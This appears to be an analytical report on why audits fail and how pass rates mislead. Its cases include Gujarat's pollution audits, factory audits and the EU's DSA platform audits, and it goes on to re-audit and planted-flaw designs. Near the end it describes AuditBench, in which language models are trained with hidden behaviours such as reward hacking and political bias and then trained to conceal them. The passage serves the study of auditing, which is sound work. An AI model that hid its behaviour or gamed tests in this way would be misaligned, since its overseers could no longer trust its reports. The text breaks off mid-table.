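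Random assignment, the higher fee and back-checks probably depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and go on inventing readings. If back-checks were the only change, the plant would still choose next year's auditor, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. Auditors who were randomly assigned but paid the old fee could not afford to take the samples.

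The researchers estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the results might weaken over a longer period, for example if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

An AI regulator would find the back-checks harder to copy. The limit for particles in smoke is 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and two competent people with the same equipment should get similar readings. But two honest auditors may disagree about whether a hiring tool has an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so a bonus for matching the second opinion could reward conformity more than accurate auditing.

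### Who pays for factory audits

In 2012 a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows. Weeks earlier, auditors had certified the factory under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that forbids such hazards. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) gives this as an example of what brands risk when they rely on auditors to check their suppliers.

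Short and colleagues analysed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The auditors checked for violations of the brands' codes of conduct on matters such as child labour, working hours and fire safety, and found an average of 6.5 per audit. The researchers compared audits of the same factory at different times, so lasting differences between factories do not affect the results.

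Auditors reported 8 percent fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand paid (5.9 rather than 6.5). They reported 4 percent fewer if someone on the team had audited the factory before. Teams reported 0.14 more violations for each additional training course their best-trained member had taken, so who paid made about as much difference as four courses. All-male teams reported fewer violations than all-female or mixed teams.

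These figures count the violations that auditors recorded. Nobody re-inspected the factories, so a lower count could mean that auditors missed or omitted violations, or that there were fewer to find. In interviews, managers told Short and colleagues that a factory's record did not influence the brand's decision about who should pay. This makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

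The effect is far smaller than the one in Gujarat. This may be because the brands usually decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid for its audit could not easily replace a strict auditor. If that is right, the power to choose the auditor matters more than who pays. The two studies differ in many other ways, including how they measured accuracy and how easily an auditor could invent results.

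Payment is only one source of leniency. In *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, Short and Toffel review research on several kinds of auditor and find that auditors tend to be more lenient when the client is long-standing, when they can sell the client other services, and when they face more competition.

### X's change of auditor

An AI-related case followed the first audits under the DSA. The law requires the largest platforms to identify and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to fundamental rights or public debate, including risks from their recommender systems. In December 2023 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X, formerly Twitter, had met these and other duties.

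FTI Consulting (2024) audited X between March and August 2024 and gave negative conclusions on X's duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. Albert reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that no other auditor gave a negative conclusion on these duties in the first round, which covered 19 platforms and search engines. FTI found gaps in how X had assessed the effects of its recommender systems, content moderation and advertising. X told FTI that it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but did not provide that assessment. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* praises FTI for documenting such failings while the Commission's investigation was under way.

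X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. It argued that the Commission was still investigating, that the meaning of the duties was uncertain, and that FTI's findings might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision. X hired BDO, an accounting firm, for the second round. BDO gave no conclusion on duties for which the Commission was investigating X. This was in line with guidance from an industry group to which BDO belonged. X also described the scope of the audits differently in its two formal replies. Its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) describes an audit of "all the obligations" that the law lists for audit, while its *Audit Implementation Report* (2025) describes an audit of all "applicable and auditable" ones.

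Albert thinks X chose an auditor it could expect to withhold its opinion. The order of events fits that explanation. Only one other platform, AliExpress, changed auditors between the two rounds. But Albert cites no statement or document giving X's reason, and a company may also change auditors over price or staffing, or because the auditor no longer wants the work.

BDO's decision to withhold a conclusion is weak evidence of why X left FTI, because X would probably have received the same result from most of the available firms. EY, Deloitte and KPMG, which carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, belong to the same industry group, and auditors had already withheld conclusions on systemic risk for four other platforms under investigation.

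Platforms do not generally dismiss auditors for criticism. Every first-round report except Wikipedia's contained some negative conclusion, according to Gjorgjiev (2026), and 17 of the 19 platforms kept their auditor. FTI's conclusions were unusual because they concerned the law's central duties and came during an open investigation. With only one such case, nobody can tell whether FTI lost the client because of them.

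Whatever X's motive, the change affects auditors' incentives because other auditors can see that the firm with the harshest opinion on systemic risk lost the client, and that the law allowed this. X also went from negative results on these duties to no result, although no auditor had concluded that X had fixed the problems.

Companies can put pressure on an assessor without paying it. Brundage and colleagues point out that outside assessors of frontier AI need the developer's cooperation to access its next model. Assessors may therefore avoid findings or disclosures that would endanger the relationship. A nonprofit that accepts no fee has the same problem if the developer can stop inviting it.

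### Reputation, liability and repeat business

*On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) explains DeAngelo's argument that an auditor's other clients can give it a reason to report honestly. Auditors have to learn how a new client works, so they bid low for the first year and make their profit later. The client can then pressure the auditor by threatening to leave before the auditor has recovered its investment. But an auditor caught hiding a breach may lose all its other clients as well.

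Suppose an auditor has 50 equally profitable clients and will certainly lose one if it reports a breach. If it hides the breach, it loses all 50 if exposed and none otherwise. Hiding the breach is more profitable only if the chance of exposure is below 1 in 50, or 2 percent. For an auditor with five clients, the limit is 20 percent. By this argument, large firms should be more honest than small ones.

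Simunic and Stein object that nobody had shown that the learning costs were significant, and that the argument leaves unclear why a large firm would be better at finding breaches. The argument also assumes that someone may expose the auditor. In finance, bankruptcies and corrected accounts sometimes expose an auditor, but a rejected job applicant rarely learns anything that would show an audit of the hiring software was wrong.

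There is evidence that an auditor's reputation matters. In a doctoral thesis, Erinc reports research with Angela Pettinicchio which found that companies prefer audit firms with better results in PCAOB inspections. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some signs that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, but this was evidently not enough to make most audits there reliable.

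*The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger case for the existing system in the United States, where listed companies pay their auditors. It concludes that audit opinions are extraordinarily accurate, despite the high deficiency rates in PCAOB inspections, and that members of audit committees, the company directors who are the main judges of the auditor's work, value accuracy highly. When companies disclosed material restatements, the loss in market value was about $2.50 for every $10,000 of the market's average value in a year. But restatements leave out errors that nobody found, and the result comes from a market with public inspections, lawsuits and audit committees, most of which AI auditing still lacks. Auditors paid by their clients can therefore be accurate under those conditions, but client payment could still do harm elsewhere.

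The threat of lawsuits should discourage auditors from passing a company they know to be breaking the rules, but it may also discourage them from giving any conclusion. The industry group justifies withholding opinions during an investigation by saying that the Commission may have evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert thinks auditors also fear that a clear opinion could later conflict with the Commission's decision and expose them to legal claims. Under DeAngelo's definition, an auditor that finds a breach but gives no conclusion has failed to report it, so stricter liability could lower the detection rate if the law lets auditors withhold a conclusion.

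An auditor who returns to the same company already knows its systems and can work faster. Several managers of auditing firms told Short and colleagues that sending the same auditor back to a factory could make the audit cheaper for this reason. But in the factory data, returning auditors reported fewer violations, either because they had become friendly with factory managers or because they kept looking in the same places.

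### Rotation and public auditors

Mandatory rotation, which forces companies to change auditors after some years, is meant to prevent such ties. Three former chairs of the SEC supported it when Congress was writing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but Congress did not adopt it. The main drawback is that each new auditor has to learn the client's business. Duflo and colleagues suggest that regulators assign auditors for longer than a year where this takes a lot of work, as it does in finance. Learning the business of an AI developer with complex internal systems could also take a lot of work, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

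Gujarat already had a three-year rotation limit when its audits were failing. Rotation did little there because the plant still chose the next auditor, and every candidate had a reason to seem lenient. A similar rule under the DSA could even have given a platform a legal reason to replace an auditor it found too strict. Short and colleagues recommend that brands change the individual auditors but keep the firm, which is cheaper. This would bring a fresh view of the factory, but the firm would still want to keep the client.

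A public auditor doesn't need to please the company, but it can lack time or expertise. Gujarat's High Court created the private audits in 1996 because inspections by the state regulator, which was responsible for about 20,000 plants, seemed to be failing. Short and colleagues cite several studies in which government inspectors applied the same rules very differently, and one in which an ongoing relationship with an inspector led to milder penalties.

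Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments alone would have enough technical expertise, staff and speed to audit frontier AI. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while its American counterpart has far less. Brundage and colleagues name insurers, industry levies and funds run by regulators as other ways to pay private auditors, but recommend none of them yet because there is so little evidence on how well they work. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was not working for a client, yet it missed most of the potential problems that the State Comptroller's staff later found.

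## How separate audit results are counted into a pass rate

Even when auditors report everything they find, the pass rate depends on how their conclusions are counted. Whoever calculates it must decide what counts as one audit, how to treat an audit that reaches no conclusion, and whether a company that fails and tries again counts once or twice. For the platform audits under the Digital Services Act, these choices alone can move the pass rate from under 10 percent to over 90 percent.

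### One set of audits, several pass rates

FTI Consulting's *Independent Audit* of X (2024) lists 78 obligations under the Act, from naming a contact point to reducing systemic risks. Under the Commission's rules for these audits, one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers the 23 reports that platforms published in the second round, in late 2025. KPMG is a DSA auditor whose clients include TikTok, so it has an interest in how the audits are perceived. But the reports are public, so anyone can check its count. The table shows the pass rates calculated from its figures.

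| What is counted in the second round | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Conclusions on single obligations, positive with or without comments | 94% |
| Conclusions on single obligations, positive without comments | 79% |
| Platforms with an overall opinion (2 of 21) | 10% |
| Platforms with a published report (2 of 23) | 9% |
| Platforms that had to have an audit (2 of 25) | 8% |

The last row includes Temu and the pornography site XNXX, which had published no audit report by December 2025.

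Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* mentions 23 platforms in the second round but gives results for only 21, of which 19 were negative, one was positive (Stripchat) and one was positive with comments (Snapchat). The missing two are Facebook and Instagram, whose auditor gave no overall opinion because the Commission was investigating so many of their obligations. KPMG inferred the passes for Stripchat and Snapchat, since neither platform's audit report stated an overall opinion. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) reports that the Commission has dropped Stripchat's designation as a very large platform, so Stripchat will not add another pass.

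In the first round, every report except Wikipedia's contained a negative conclusion. Under the Commission's rule, one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so 18 of the 19 overall opinions should have been negative. KPMG's chart shows 84 percent negative, or 16 of 19, and the other two platforms with negative conclusions apparently received no overall opinion. For individual obligations, 72 percent of first-round conclusions were positive without comments and 17 percent were positive with comments.

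Platforms rarely pass overall, mainly because a negative conclusion on any one obligation is enough to fail them. Suppose an auditor examines 60 obligations and each has an independent 6 percent chance of a negative conclusion, which was the average in the second round. The platform would then have a 0.94⁶⁰, or 2.4 percent, chance of passing all 60. Real failures are not independent, but the calculation shows how platforms can pass 94 percent of obligations and still almost never pass overall.

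Google's platforms complied with 94 percent of the audited obligations, yet each received a negative overall opinion (Google, 2025). Google objects that a negative conclusion may concern an isolated event or the way a platform documents its compliance. The objection is fair, because the overall opinion doesn't distinguish a platform with one minor fault from one with 20 serious faults.

The share of obligations passed has the opposite weakness, because it gives every duty the same weight. All the platforms met the duty to have a contact point for the authorities. But 43 percent of the conclusions were negative, up from 15 percent a year earlier, on the duty to tell people promptly what happened to their reports of illegal content and how to challenge the decision. A platform can make up for failing the second duty in the average by passing the first.

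The pass rate also depends on what counts as a single obligation. The auditors of Wikipedia and Stripchat gave conclusions on whole articles of the law, and KPMG copied each conclusion to every obligation in the article. A negative conclusion on an article with six obligations therefore counts six times. This method may have exaggerated Wikipedia's change from no negative conclusions in the first round to the highest share of any platform in the second.

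Auditors also differ in how they classify faults that a platform repaired during the year. The audit report for Google Play (Google, 2025) has a category for partial compliance that the platform later corrected, and classes it as negative. KPMG found that some auditors classed repaired faults as "positive with comments". The same repaired fault could therefore lower one platform's pass rate but not another's.

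### Audits that reach no conclusion

A *disclaimer of opinion* is an auditor's statement that it reaches no conclusion on a point. KPMG leaves disclaimers out of its pass rates of 72 and 79 percent. This can skew the rates because most auditors issue disclaimers on obligations where the Commission is already investigating the platform, not at random.

In the first round of audits, EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations, and KPMG gave none on six of TikTok's, according to DSA Observatory. Both groups include the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, to protect minors and to give researchers access to public data.

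DSA Observatory rejects the auditors' argument that the Commission may have evidence they have not seen. The law contains no exception for obligations under investigation, and EY itself stated that Facebook had cooperated fully. More evidence could prove any auditor wrong, so the same reasoning would excuse auditors from almost any conclusion. Still, a disclaimer is more honest than a pass the auditor doesn't believe in. It misleads readers only when someone leaves the obligation out of the pass rate calculation.

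The next table shows the effect on four duties in the second round. The counts are worked out from KPMG's rounded percentages.

| Duty | Pass | Negative | No conclusion | Pass rate without disclaimers | Passes as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks | 17 | 1 | 4 | 94% | 77% |
| Reduce systemic risks | 17 | 2 | 4 | 89% | 74% |
| Protect minors | 16 | 2 | 3 | 89% | 76% |
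| Give researchers access to public data | 16 | 0 | 5 | 100% | 76% |

If every auditor had reached a conclusion on the duty to assess systemic risks, the pass rate would have been between 77 percent (if all four missing conclusions were negative) and 95 percent (if all four were positive). The true rate is probably closer to 77 percent than it would be if the conclusions were missing at random, because the Commission had reasons to investigate these platforms.

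Disclaimers can also make compliance appear to improve. Suppose that of 100 conclusions, 72 are positive, 17 positive with comments and 11 negative, as in the first round. A year later the platforms behave as before, but auditors give no conclusion on six of the 11 obligations that had failed. Of the remaining 94 conclusions, 77 percent are positive and 5 percent negative. The actual figures for the second round were 79 and 6 percent.

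Some of the improvement still appears to be real, because negative conclusions became rarer on several duties where auditors issued few disclaimers, such as publishing content moderation figures. The second round also included four platforms that had not been audited before, so the two averages describe different groups. A fair comparison would follow the same obligations at the same platforms and count how many moved from negative to positive and how many from negative to no conclusion.

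X made the second kind of move on some of its most important duties. After it changed auditors, it received no negative conclusions on individual obligations. Its new auditor, BDO, still gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations. EY gave Facebook and Instagram no overall opinion for the same reason. The count of 19 platforms with negative opinions therefore depends partly on how each firm treats unfinished investigations.

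### What the auditors examined

The pass rates for systemic risk and recommender systems are the most relevant to AI, but they mostly reflect paperwork. Albert read all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors largely checked whether a platform had a documented process for assessing risks and had linked each risk to a countermeasure. When auditors recommended changes, they usually asked for clearer policies or better records. Few checked whether the platform had identified the right risks.

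In its audit of YouTube, EY inspected the criteria and thresholds that YouTube used to score the likelihood and severity of each risk. DSA Observatory could not tell from the audit report whether EY had questioned those criteria or estimated the risks itself. An auditor could inspect the criteria and thresholds properly and still pass a platform that had scored a serious risk as minor.

Platforms also supplied some of the definitions. Under its contract with Meta, the owner of Facebook, EY would give no opinions on how to interpret the law. The Act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, and Facebook had set the threshold for "frequently" at seven violations in a year. EY compared Facebook's conduct with such definitions, and DSA Observatory found no instance in which EY called one inadequate.

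None of the second-round conclusions on recommender systems were negative, compared with 13 to 25 percent in the first round. The duties audited require platforms to explain the main factors that determine what users see and to offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling, but they do not limit what the system may recommend. EY, KPMG and Deloitte each added a general statement that they gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of the platform's algorithms. The absence of negative conclusions therefore does not show that recommender systems are safe.

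Even the narrower result may overstate compliance. Campaign groups had complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep users on the feed without profiling after they chose it. EY did not raise this as a problem in its first-round report and had not set out what a genuine choice would require.

Auditors can also agree on a result while measuring different things. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares audits of eight platforms' duty to let influencers label their advertising. All eight passed, but their auditors interpreted the duty differently, and some tested it more rigorously than others. Counting eight passes hides that some platforms might have failed another auditor's test.

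### The third round

Platforms began publishing their third set of reports in late 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) noted on 1 December that some were still missing, so any pass rate calculated now would cover only the platforms that published early. It also points out that the documents do not address whether the companies are keeping users safe.

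Auditors do sometimes judge substance. For example, Pornhub again declined to introduce site-wide age checks, arguing that they would endanger adults' privacy and push people towards less safe alternatives. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. In a pass rate, this negative conclusion counts the same as one about a badly formatted transparency report.

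The third round will be hard to compare with the second because the auditors have more to examine. Audits now cover a code of conduct on disinformation for the platforms that signed it, and new rules have made the duty to give researchers access to data more detailed. If the pass rate falls, it may be because the audits include more obligations that are difficult to meet.

The group of platforms is also changing. In August 2026 the Commission designated Roblox and Reddit as very large platforms and ChatGPT as a very large search engine, according to Peers. The DSA's stricter duties begin to apply four months after a company receives notice of its designation, so ChatGPT has not yet had its first audit. That will be the first DSA audit of a service built around a chatbot, and averaging its result with those of marketplaces and social networks would make it hard to see.

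### Comparing opinions with fines

One way to test criterion validity is to compare the auditors' conclusions with the Commission's findings. By the end of July 2026 the Commission had fined X, Temu and AliExpress under the DSA.

| Platform and fine | Breaches the Commission found | Earlier audit conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| X, €120 million, December 2025 | Deceptive "verified" badges, a faulty advertising register, obstacles to researchers | 2024: register compliant, controls against deceptive design too weak. 2025: no conclusion |
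| Temu, €200 million, May 2026 | Inadequate risk assessment | No audit published by December 2025 |
| AliExpress, €550 million, July 2026 | Inadequate assessment and reduction of risks | 2024: no conclusion |

The clearest conflict concerns X's advertising register. Platforms must keep a public, searchable record of the advertisements they show. FTI concluded in 2024 that X complied, although it found the search function impractical. X cited this conclusion in its defence, and the Commission answered that an audit informs its work but does not bind it (European Commission, *Commission Decision*, 2025).

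The Commission had evidence that the register was incomplete. A researcher had collected advertisements shown to 151 users in France, and only 58 percent of a random sample of 250 were in the register. The Commission also found that X made users wait 200 seconds for each report, though its own tests produced the same reports in 15 seconds without errors.

FTI, the auditor, found part of the problem when it tried to query X's advertisement register automatically and got an error. The law requires platforms to let other software do this, and the Commission thought the error alone pointed to a breach. FTI had the access it needed but still reached a favourable conclusion. FTI and the Commission disagreed partly about the law, because FTI accepted a register that linked to the advertisements instead of containing them and the Commission did not.

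FTI did better on deceptive design. It reported that X had no established process for finding and removing manipulative features, but its summary does not mention the "verified" badges for which the Commission later fined X. By the time the Commission made its decision, X's second audit had replaced these conclusions with disclaimers because all three breaches were under investigation.

No comparison is possible for Temu. The European Commission found that Temu had based its 2024 risk assessment on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site (*Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). An independent organisation bought products on the site for the Commission, and a very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests. A DSA auditor could have bought chargers too, but an audit that inspected only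 the risk assessment process might have missed the problem.

AliExpress's first auditor, KPMG, gave no opinion on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the company breached both. For example, it had not realistically assessed whether it had enough staff to review products that might be illegal, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU fines AliExpress €550 million over DSA breaches* (2026). A pass rate that leaves out disclaimers (cases where the auditor gives no opinion) would not include either duty.

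Across the three fines, the audits produced one clearly wrong pass, one partial warning and several results with no conclusion. This is too little data to estimate a detection rate. A better estimate is also unlikely, because auditors stop giving conclusions once the Commission opens an investigation, and those are the cases in which it later decides whether there was a breach.

#### Why fines are an imperfect yardstick

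A platform that has not been fined has not necessarily complied. By January 2026 the Commission had sent 58 requests for information under the DSA. These had led to 15 investigations, only three of which it had concluded. The Commission chose which topics to examine, and most of its requests concerned systemic risk, recommender systems and advertising. Nobody has checked the auditors' positive conclusions on most other duties.

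A platform can also avoid both a fine and a finding of breach by offering binding commitments before the final decision. AliExpress did this for concerns about the transparency of its advertising and recommender systems, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act*. If an auditor had failed AliExpress on these duties, comparing audit results with fines would wrongly count the failure as a false alarm. Fines may not be final either. DW (2026) reported that AliExpress planned to appeal.

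The Commission's findings depend partly on the audits, because it reads the reports and used FTI's failed test against X. This can make auditors look more accurate than they are. Suppose auditors fail 120 of 300 violators, a detection rate of 40 percent, and pass the other 180. The regulator then investigates half of the violators that failed and a tenth of those that passed, uncovering 60 in the first group and 18 in the second. Of the 78 violators it knows about, the auditors caught 60, or 77 percent. Medical researchers call this *verification bias*, and they avoid it by giving the more accurate test to a random sample of patients, including those who tested negative.

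Enforcement is therefore more useful for finding individual wrong passes than for measuring how accurate audits are. The Commission's decision on X is good evidence that a DSA pass can be wrong, but three fines are not enough to estimate how often that happens.

### Companies that try again

A pass rate also depends on how it treats second attempts. If a violator has a chance p of passing each audit and the audits are independent, the chance that it passes at least once in k attempts is:

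1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A noncompliant system with a 40 percent chance of passing on each attempt has a 78 percent chance (1 − 0.6³) of passing at least once in three attempts, even though neither the system nor the strictness of the audit changes.

Suppose again that 700 of 1,000 systems comply and pass an audit 95 percent of the time, while the other 300 do not comply and pass 40 percent of the time. If a system fails, its maker may have it audited up to two more times without changing it.

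| | After one attempt | After up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant systems that have passed | 665 | 700 |
| Violators that have passed | 120 | 235 |
| Share of systems that have passed | 79% | 94% |
| Passed systems that comply | 85% | 75% |

A certifier could truthfully advertise that 94 percent of its customers obtain a certificate. It could also report that 71 percent of its audits end in a pass, since about 1,325 audits produced 935 certificates. Only 75 percent of the certified systems comply, which a buyer would want to know but couldn't learn from either pass rate.

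How much retries help violators depends on why violators pass. If 40 percent of them have faults that no auditor can see and the rest have obvious ones, the 40 percent pass on the first attempt and the rest never pass, so retries don't help. Retries help most when the audit result depends on chance, such as which cases the auditor draws, or on which auditor the violator gets. A maker that can choose a new auditor for each attempt can look for a lenient one.

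Many makers repair their systems between attempts, and in those cases a pass on the second attempt may be deserved. If a certifier published the number of attempts and the changes made before each one, readers could tell whether a system passed because of repairs or by luck.

### Applications that end without a result

The right denominator is hard to find even in an established scheme, such as the EU's certification of medical devices. According to a European Commission survey, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the Medical Device Regulation and issued 1,990 certificates by October 2022. Most of the other applications were still in progress, so the ratio of certificates to applications, 25 percent, is not a pass rate.

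The surveys also cover refusals. Notified bodies refuse some applications because the device is outside the area they may assess, the file is incomplete or the maker has put the device in the wrong risk class. They may do so before assessing the device. Counting these refusals as failures would make the assessments look stricter than they are, and readers would need a separate figure to know how often devices fail on safety.

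Withdrawals can inflate a pass rate, because a maker that expects a refusal can withdraw its application first. If a notified body issues 80 certificates, refuses five applications and sees 15 makers withdraw after it raises serious objections, its pass rate is 94 percent when only decisions are counted, but 80 percent when withdrawals are counted as failures. Some makers withdraw for harmless reasons, such as cancelling a product, so not every withdrawal should count as a failure.

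Under the Medical Device Regulation, a notified body must tell the others when a maker withdraws its application before a decision, and a maker that applies elsewhere must disclose earlier withdrawals and refusals. The AI Act asks makers to declare that they have not lodged the same application with another notified body, but its rule on sharing refusals does not cover withdrawn applications. A maker of biometric software could perhaps withdraw, change a minor feature and present the system to a second body as a new case.

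### Who seeks a pass

If certification is voluntary, the pass rate covers only companies that chose to apply, and they may differ from the rest. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011) compared websites that held a paid privacy seal from the company TRUSTe with other popular sites. Based on ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites for spam and harmful downloads, 5.4 percent of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of those without it.

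Edelman's explanation is *adverse selection*. A well-known shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it. A dubious site gains more, and can get the seal easily if the certifier checks little. The difference remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites, so it was not just because simple sites without a shop rarely need a seal. A stricter privacy seal from the Better Business Bureau did not show the same pattern. SiteAdvisor measured general safety, not only privacy, so some of the untrustworthy sites may have followed TRUSTe's rules.

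A certifier can produce this result even if it rejects some untrustworthy sites. Suppose 10 percent of 1,000 applicants are untrustworthy and the certifier rejects half of those. Of the 950 sites that pass, 50 are untrustworthy, or 5.3 percent. That is about half the rate among applicants, but still about twice the 2.5 percent rate among sites that never applied. The 95 percent pass rate doesn't show the difference between certified sites and those that never applied.

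In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission charged that TRUSTe had failed more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013 to carry out the yearly reviews that its seal was supposed to guarantee. TRUSTe settled the case for $200,000.

Selection can also work the other way, for example if careful companies were the first to seek an AI management certificate. To tell which kind of selection has taken place, researchers have to compare certified companies with companies that never applied, as Edelman did. Mandatory audits reduce selection but don't remove it when companies decide for themselves whether the law covers them, as employers do in New York.

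### When the pass rate becomes a target

When regulators, investors or customers reward a high pass rate, companies and auditors have reason to change what goes into it. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control.

Schools in Texas provide direct evidence. In the 1990s the state rated schools partly by the share of tested pupils who passed. Schools could exempt pupils, for example by placing them in special education, so that their scores would not count. Cullen and Reback (2006) found in *Tinkering Toward Accolades* that exemptions rose most among pupils whose results could cost the school a better rating. They call the manipulation moderate, but it raised pass rates without improving pupils' learning.

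An auditor could similarly raise a pass rate by issuing disclaimers, and a company could do so by narrowing the scope of a certificate. Suppose a platform fails six of its 60 obligations, for a pass rate of 90 percent. Correcting three of the faults would raise the rate to 95 percent. Getting the auditor to treat four of the six as not applicable would raise it to 96 percent (54 of 56) and cost less.

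The unit of counting also determines which failings are worth fixing for a platform. Under the DSA's overall opinion, a platform with six failings still gets a negative result if it fixes five of them. If the target is the share of obligations passed, each fix improves the result, but the platform does best by starting with the cheapest. It may rewrite a notice on its website and put off changing how its recommender system treats children.

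Auditors would be under pressure too, because ranking them by pass rate puts the stricter ones last. Judging them instead by how many companies they fail would reward false alarms.

Treating the pass rate as a target can still do some good. Pressure from published results may have led platforms to correct real faults between the first two DSA audit rounds, and Google publishes a detailed response to each negative conclusion. But narrower scopes, extra disclaimers and more lenient auditors also raise the pass rate, just as real repairs do. As more depends on the pass rate, a rise in it becomes weaker evidence of compliance, unless someone outside the scheme also checks the systems that passed.

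## Audit designs that would make pass rates informative

### Re-auditing a random sample

The most direct way to check passes is to re-audit a random sample of the systems that passed. The regulator sends a different auditor, with more time and wider access, to find out how many comply. It also re-audits the failed systems, or a sample if there are many, to see how many the first auditors wrongly failed.

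Suppose auditors have examined 200 hiring tools, passed 180 and failed 20. The regulator can afford to re-audit 65 of them. It chooses 45 of the passed tools at random and includes all 20 that failed.

| First result | Tools | Re-audited | Found non-compliant | Estimated violators in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 180 | 45 | 9 (20%) | 36 |
| Failed | 20 | 20 | 18 (90%) | 18 |
| All | 200 | 65 | 27 | 54 (27%) |

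The published fail rate is 10 percent, but an estimated 27 percent of the tools break the law. The first auditors caught 18 of the 54 violators, so their detection rate was one third. They also failed two of the 146 compliant tools, a false alarm rate of about 1 percent. In general, if there are P passes, the regulator re-audits n of them and finds b non-compliant, and the re-audit confirms f failures, then:

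violators = P × (b / n) + f

detection rate = f / violators

The estimate is rough because it depends on only nine bad passes. At 95 percent confidence, the true share of bad passes is between about 11 and 34 percent. Violators would then make up between 19 and 39 percent of all the tools, and the detection rate would be between 23 and 48 percent. The real ranges are slightly narrower, because the sample includes a quarter of all the passes. Even 19 percent is nearly twice the published fail rate.

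To estimate the share of bad passes to within 5 percentage points, the regulator would have to re-audit about 105 of the 180 passes. With 10,000 passes, it would need to re-audit only about 240. Re-audits therefore cost more relative to the size of the scheme when the scheme is small. If a re-audit costs three times as much as a first audit, the 65 re-audits in the example cost almost as much as the original 200 audits.

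A regulator can focus its re-audits on the systems that look most suspicious and still estimate the share of violators among all passed systems, as long as it also re-audits a random sample of the others and weights the results. Suppose 40 of the 180 passed tools look risky. The regulator re-audits 25 of those and finds ten violators, then re-audits 20 of the other 140 and finds two. The raw share of violators is 12 of 45, or 27 percent. Scaling each group's rate to its full size gives an estimated 16 violators among the risky tools and 14 among the others, or 17 percent of all 180. The PCAOB's published deficiency rates are raw shares.

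#### When the second auditor is wrong too

A re-audit misses any violators that the second auditor fails to detect. If that auditor catches 80 percent of the violators that passed the first audit, then 45 violators passed instead of 36, and the first auditors' detection rate is 29 percent.

The error is harder to correct if both auditors tend to miss the same faults. Suppose each misses a share p of the faults, and their misses have a correlation of ρ. By a formula that Ghanem and Al-Bander use, the share that both miss is:

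p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

If an audit and a re-audit each miss 40 percent of the faults, they both miss 16 percent when their errors are unrelated, 28 percent when the correlation is 0.5, and 40 percent when it is 1. At a correlation of 1, the re-audit finds nothing new and makes the first audit look perfect. Adding more auditors of the same kind helps little, since at a correlation of 0.5 any number of them provides less information than two independent ones. This is a practical problem for audits by AI models. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided roughly as much information as two independent votes.

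The second auditor may also interpret the law more strictly, as the European Commission did when it rejected FTI's favourable conclusion on X's advertising register. The regulator should therefore publish how many passes were overturned because the first auditor missed a fact and how many because the second read the law differently. The regulator also needs a copy of the version the first auditor examined. Otherwise, a re-audit six months later will count faults introduced by an update as faults the first auditor missed. Systems that behave better in tests could mislead both auditors unless the re-audit uses sealed sampling from real use.

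The back-checks on pollution readings in Gujarat are the best evidence that second measurements work. For AI, the nearest example is the New York State Comptroller's second look at 32 companies' bias audits, which did not cover the hiring tools themselves.

### Testing auditors with planted flaws

In a planted-flaw test, the testers know the right answer because they planted the flaw. Medical laboratories have long taken *proficiency tests* based on the same idea. US laboratories that do more than the simplest tests receive samples of known content, typically five at a time and three times a year, and generally have to get at least 80 percent right. They must test these samples the same way they test patients' samples.

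Five samples are enough to reveal a very bad laboratory but too few to measure a detection rate. An auditor who finds 60 percent of planted flaws would find at least four out of five about a third of the time. Testers would need about 90 planted flaws to estimate that auditor's detection rate to within 10 percentage points.

#### AuditBench

AI researchers now have a set of flawed models large enough for such measurements. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a language model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, for example, and another cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. They taught half the models their behaviour through example conversations and half through invented documents describing it. They then trained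 all the models not to confess, using two methods, one more effective than the other.

The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned each model, sometimes with an extra tool, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another AI model judged whether any guess was right. The agent audited every model 16 times with each tool.

The last column of the table uses the same assumptions as earlier examples: 70 percent of systems comply, and auditors pass 95 percent of those.

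| Models and tools | Hidden behaviour found | Predictive value of a pass |
|---|---|---|
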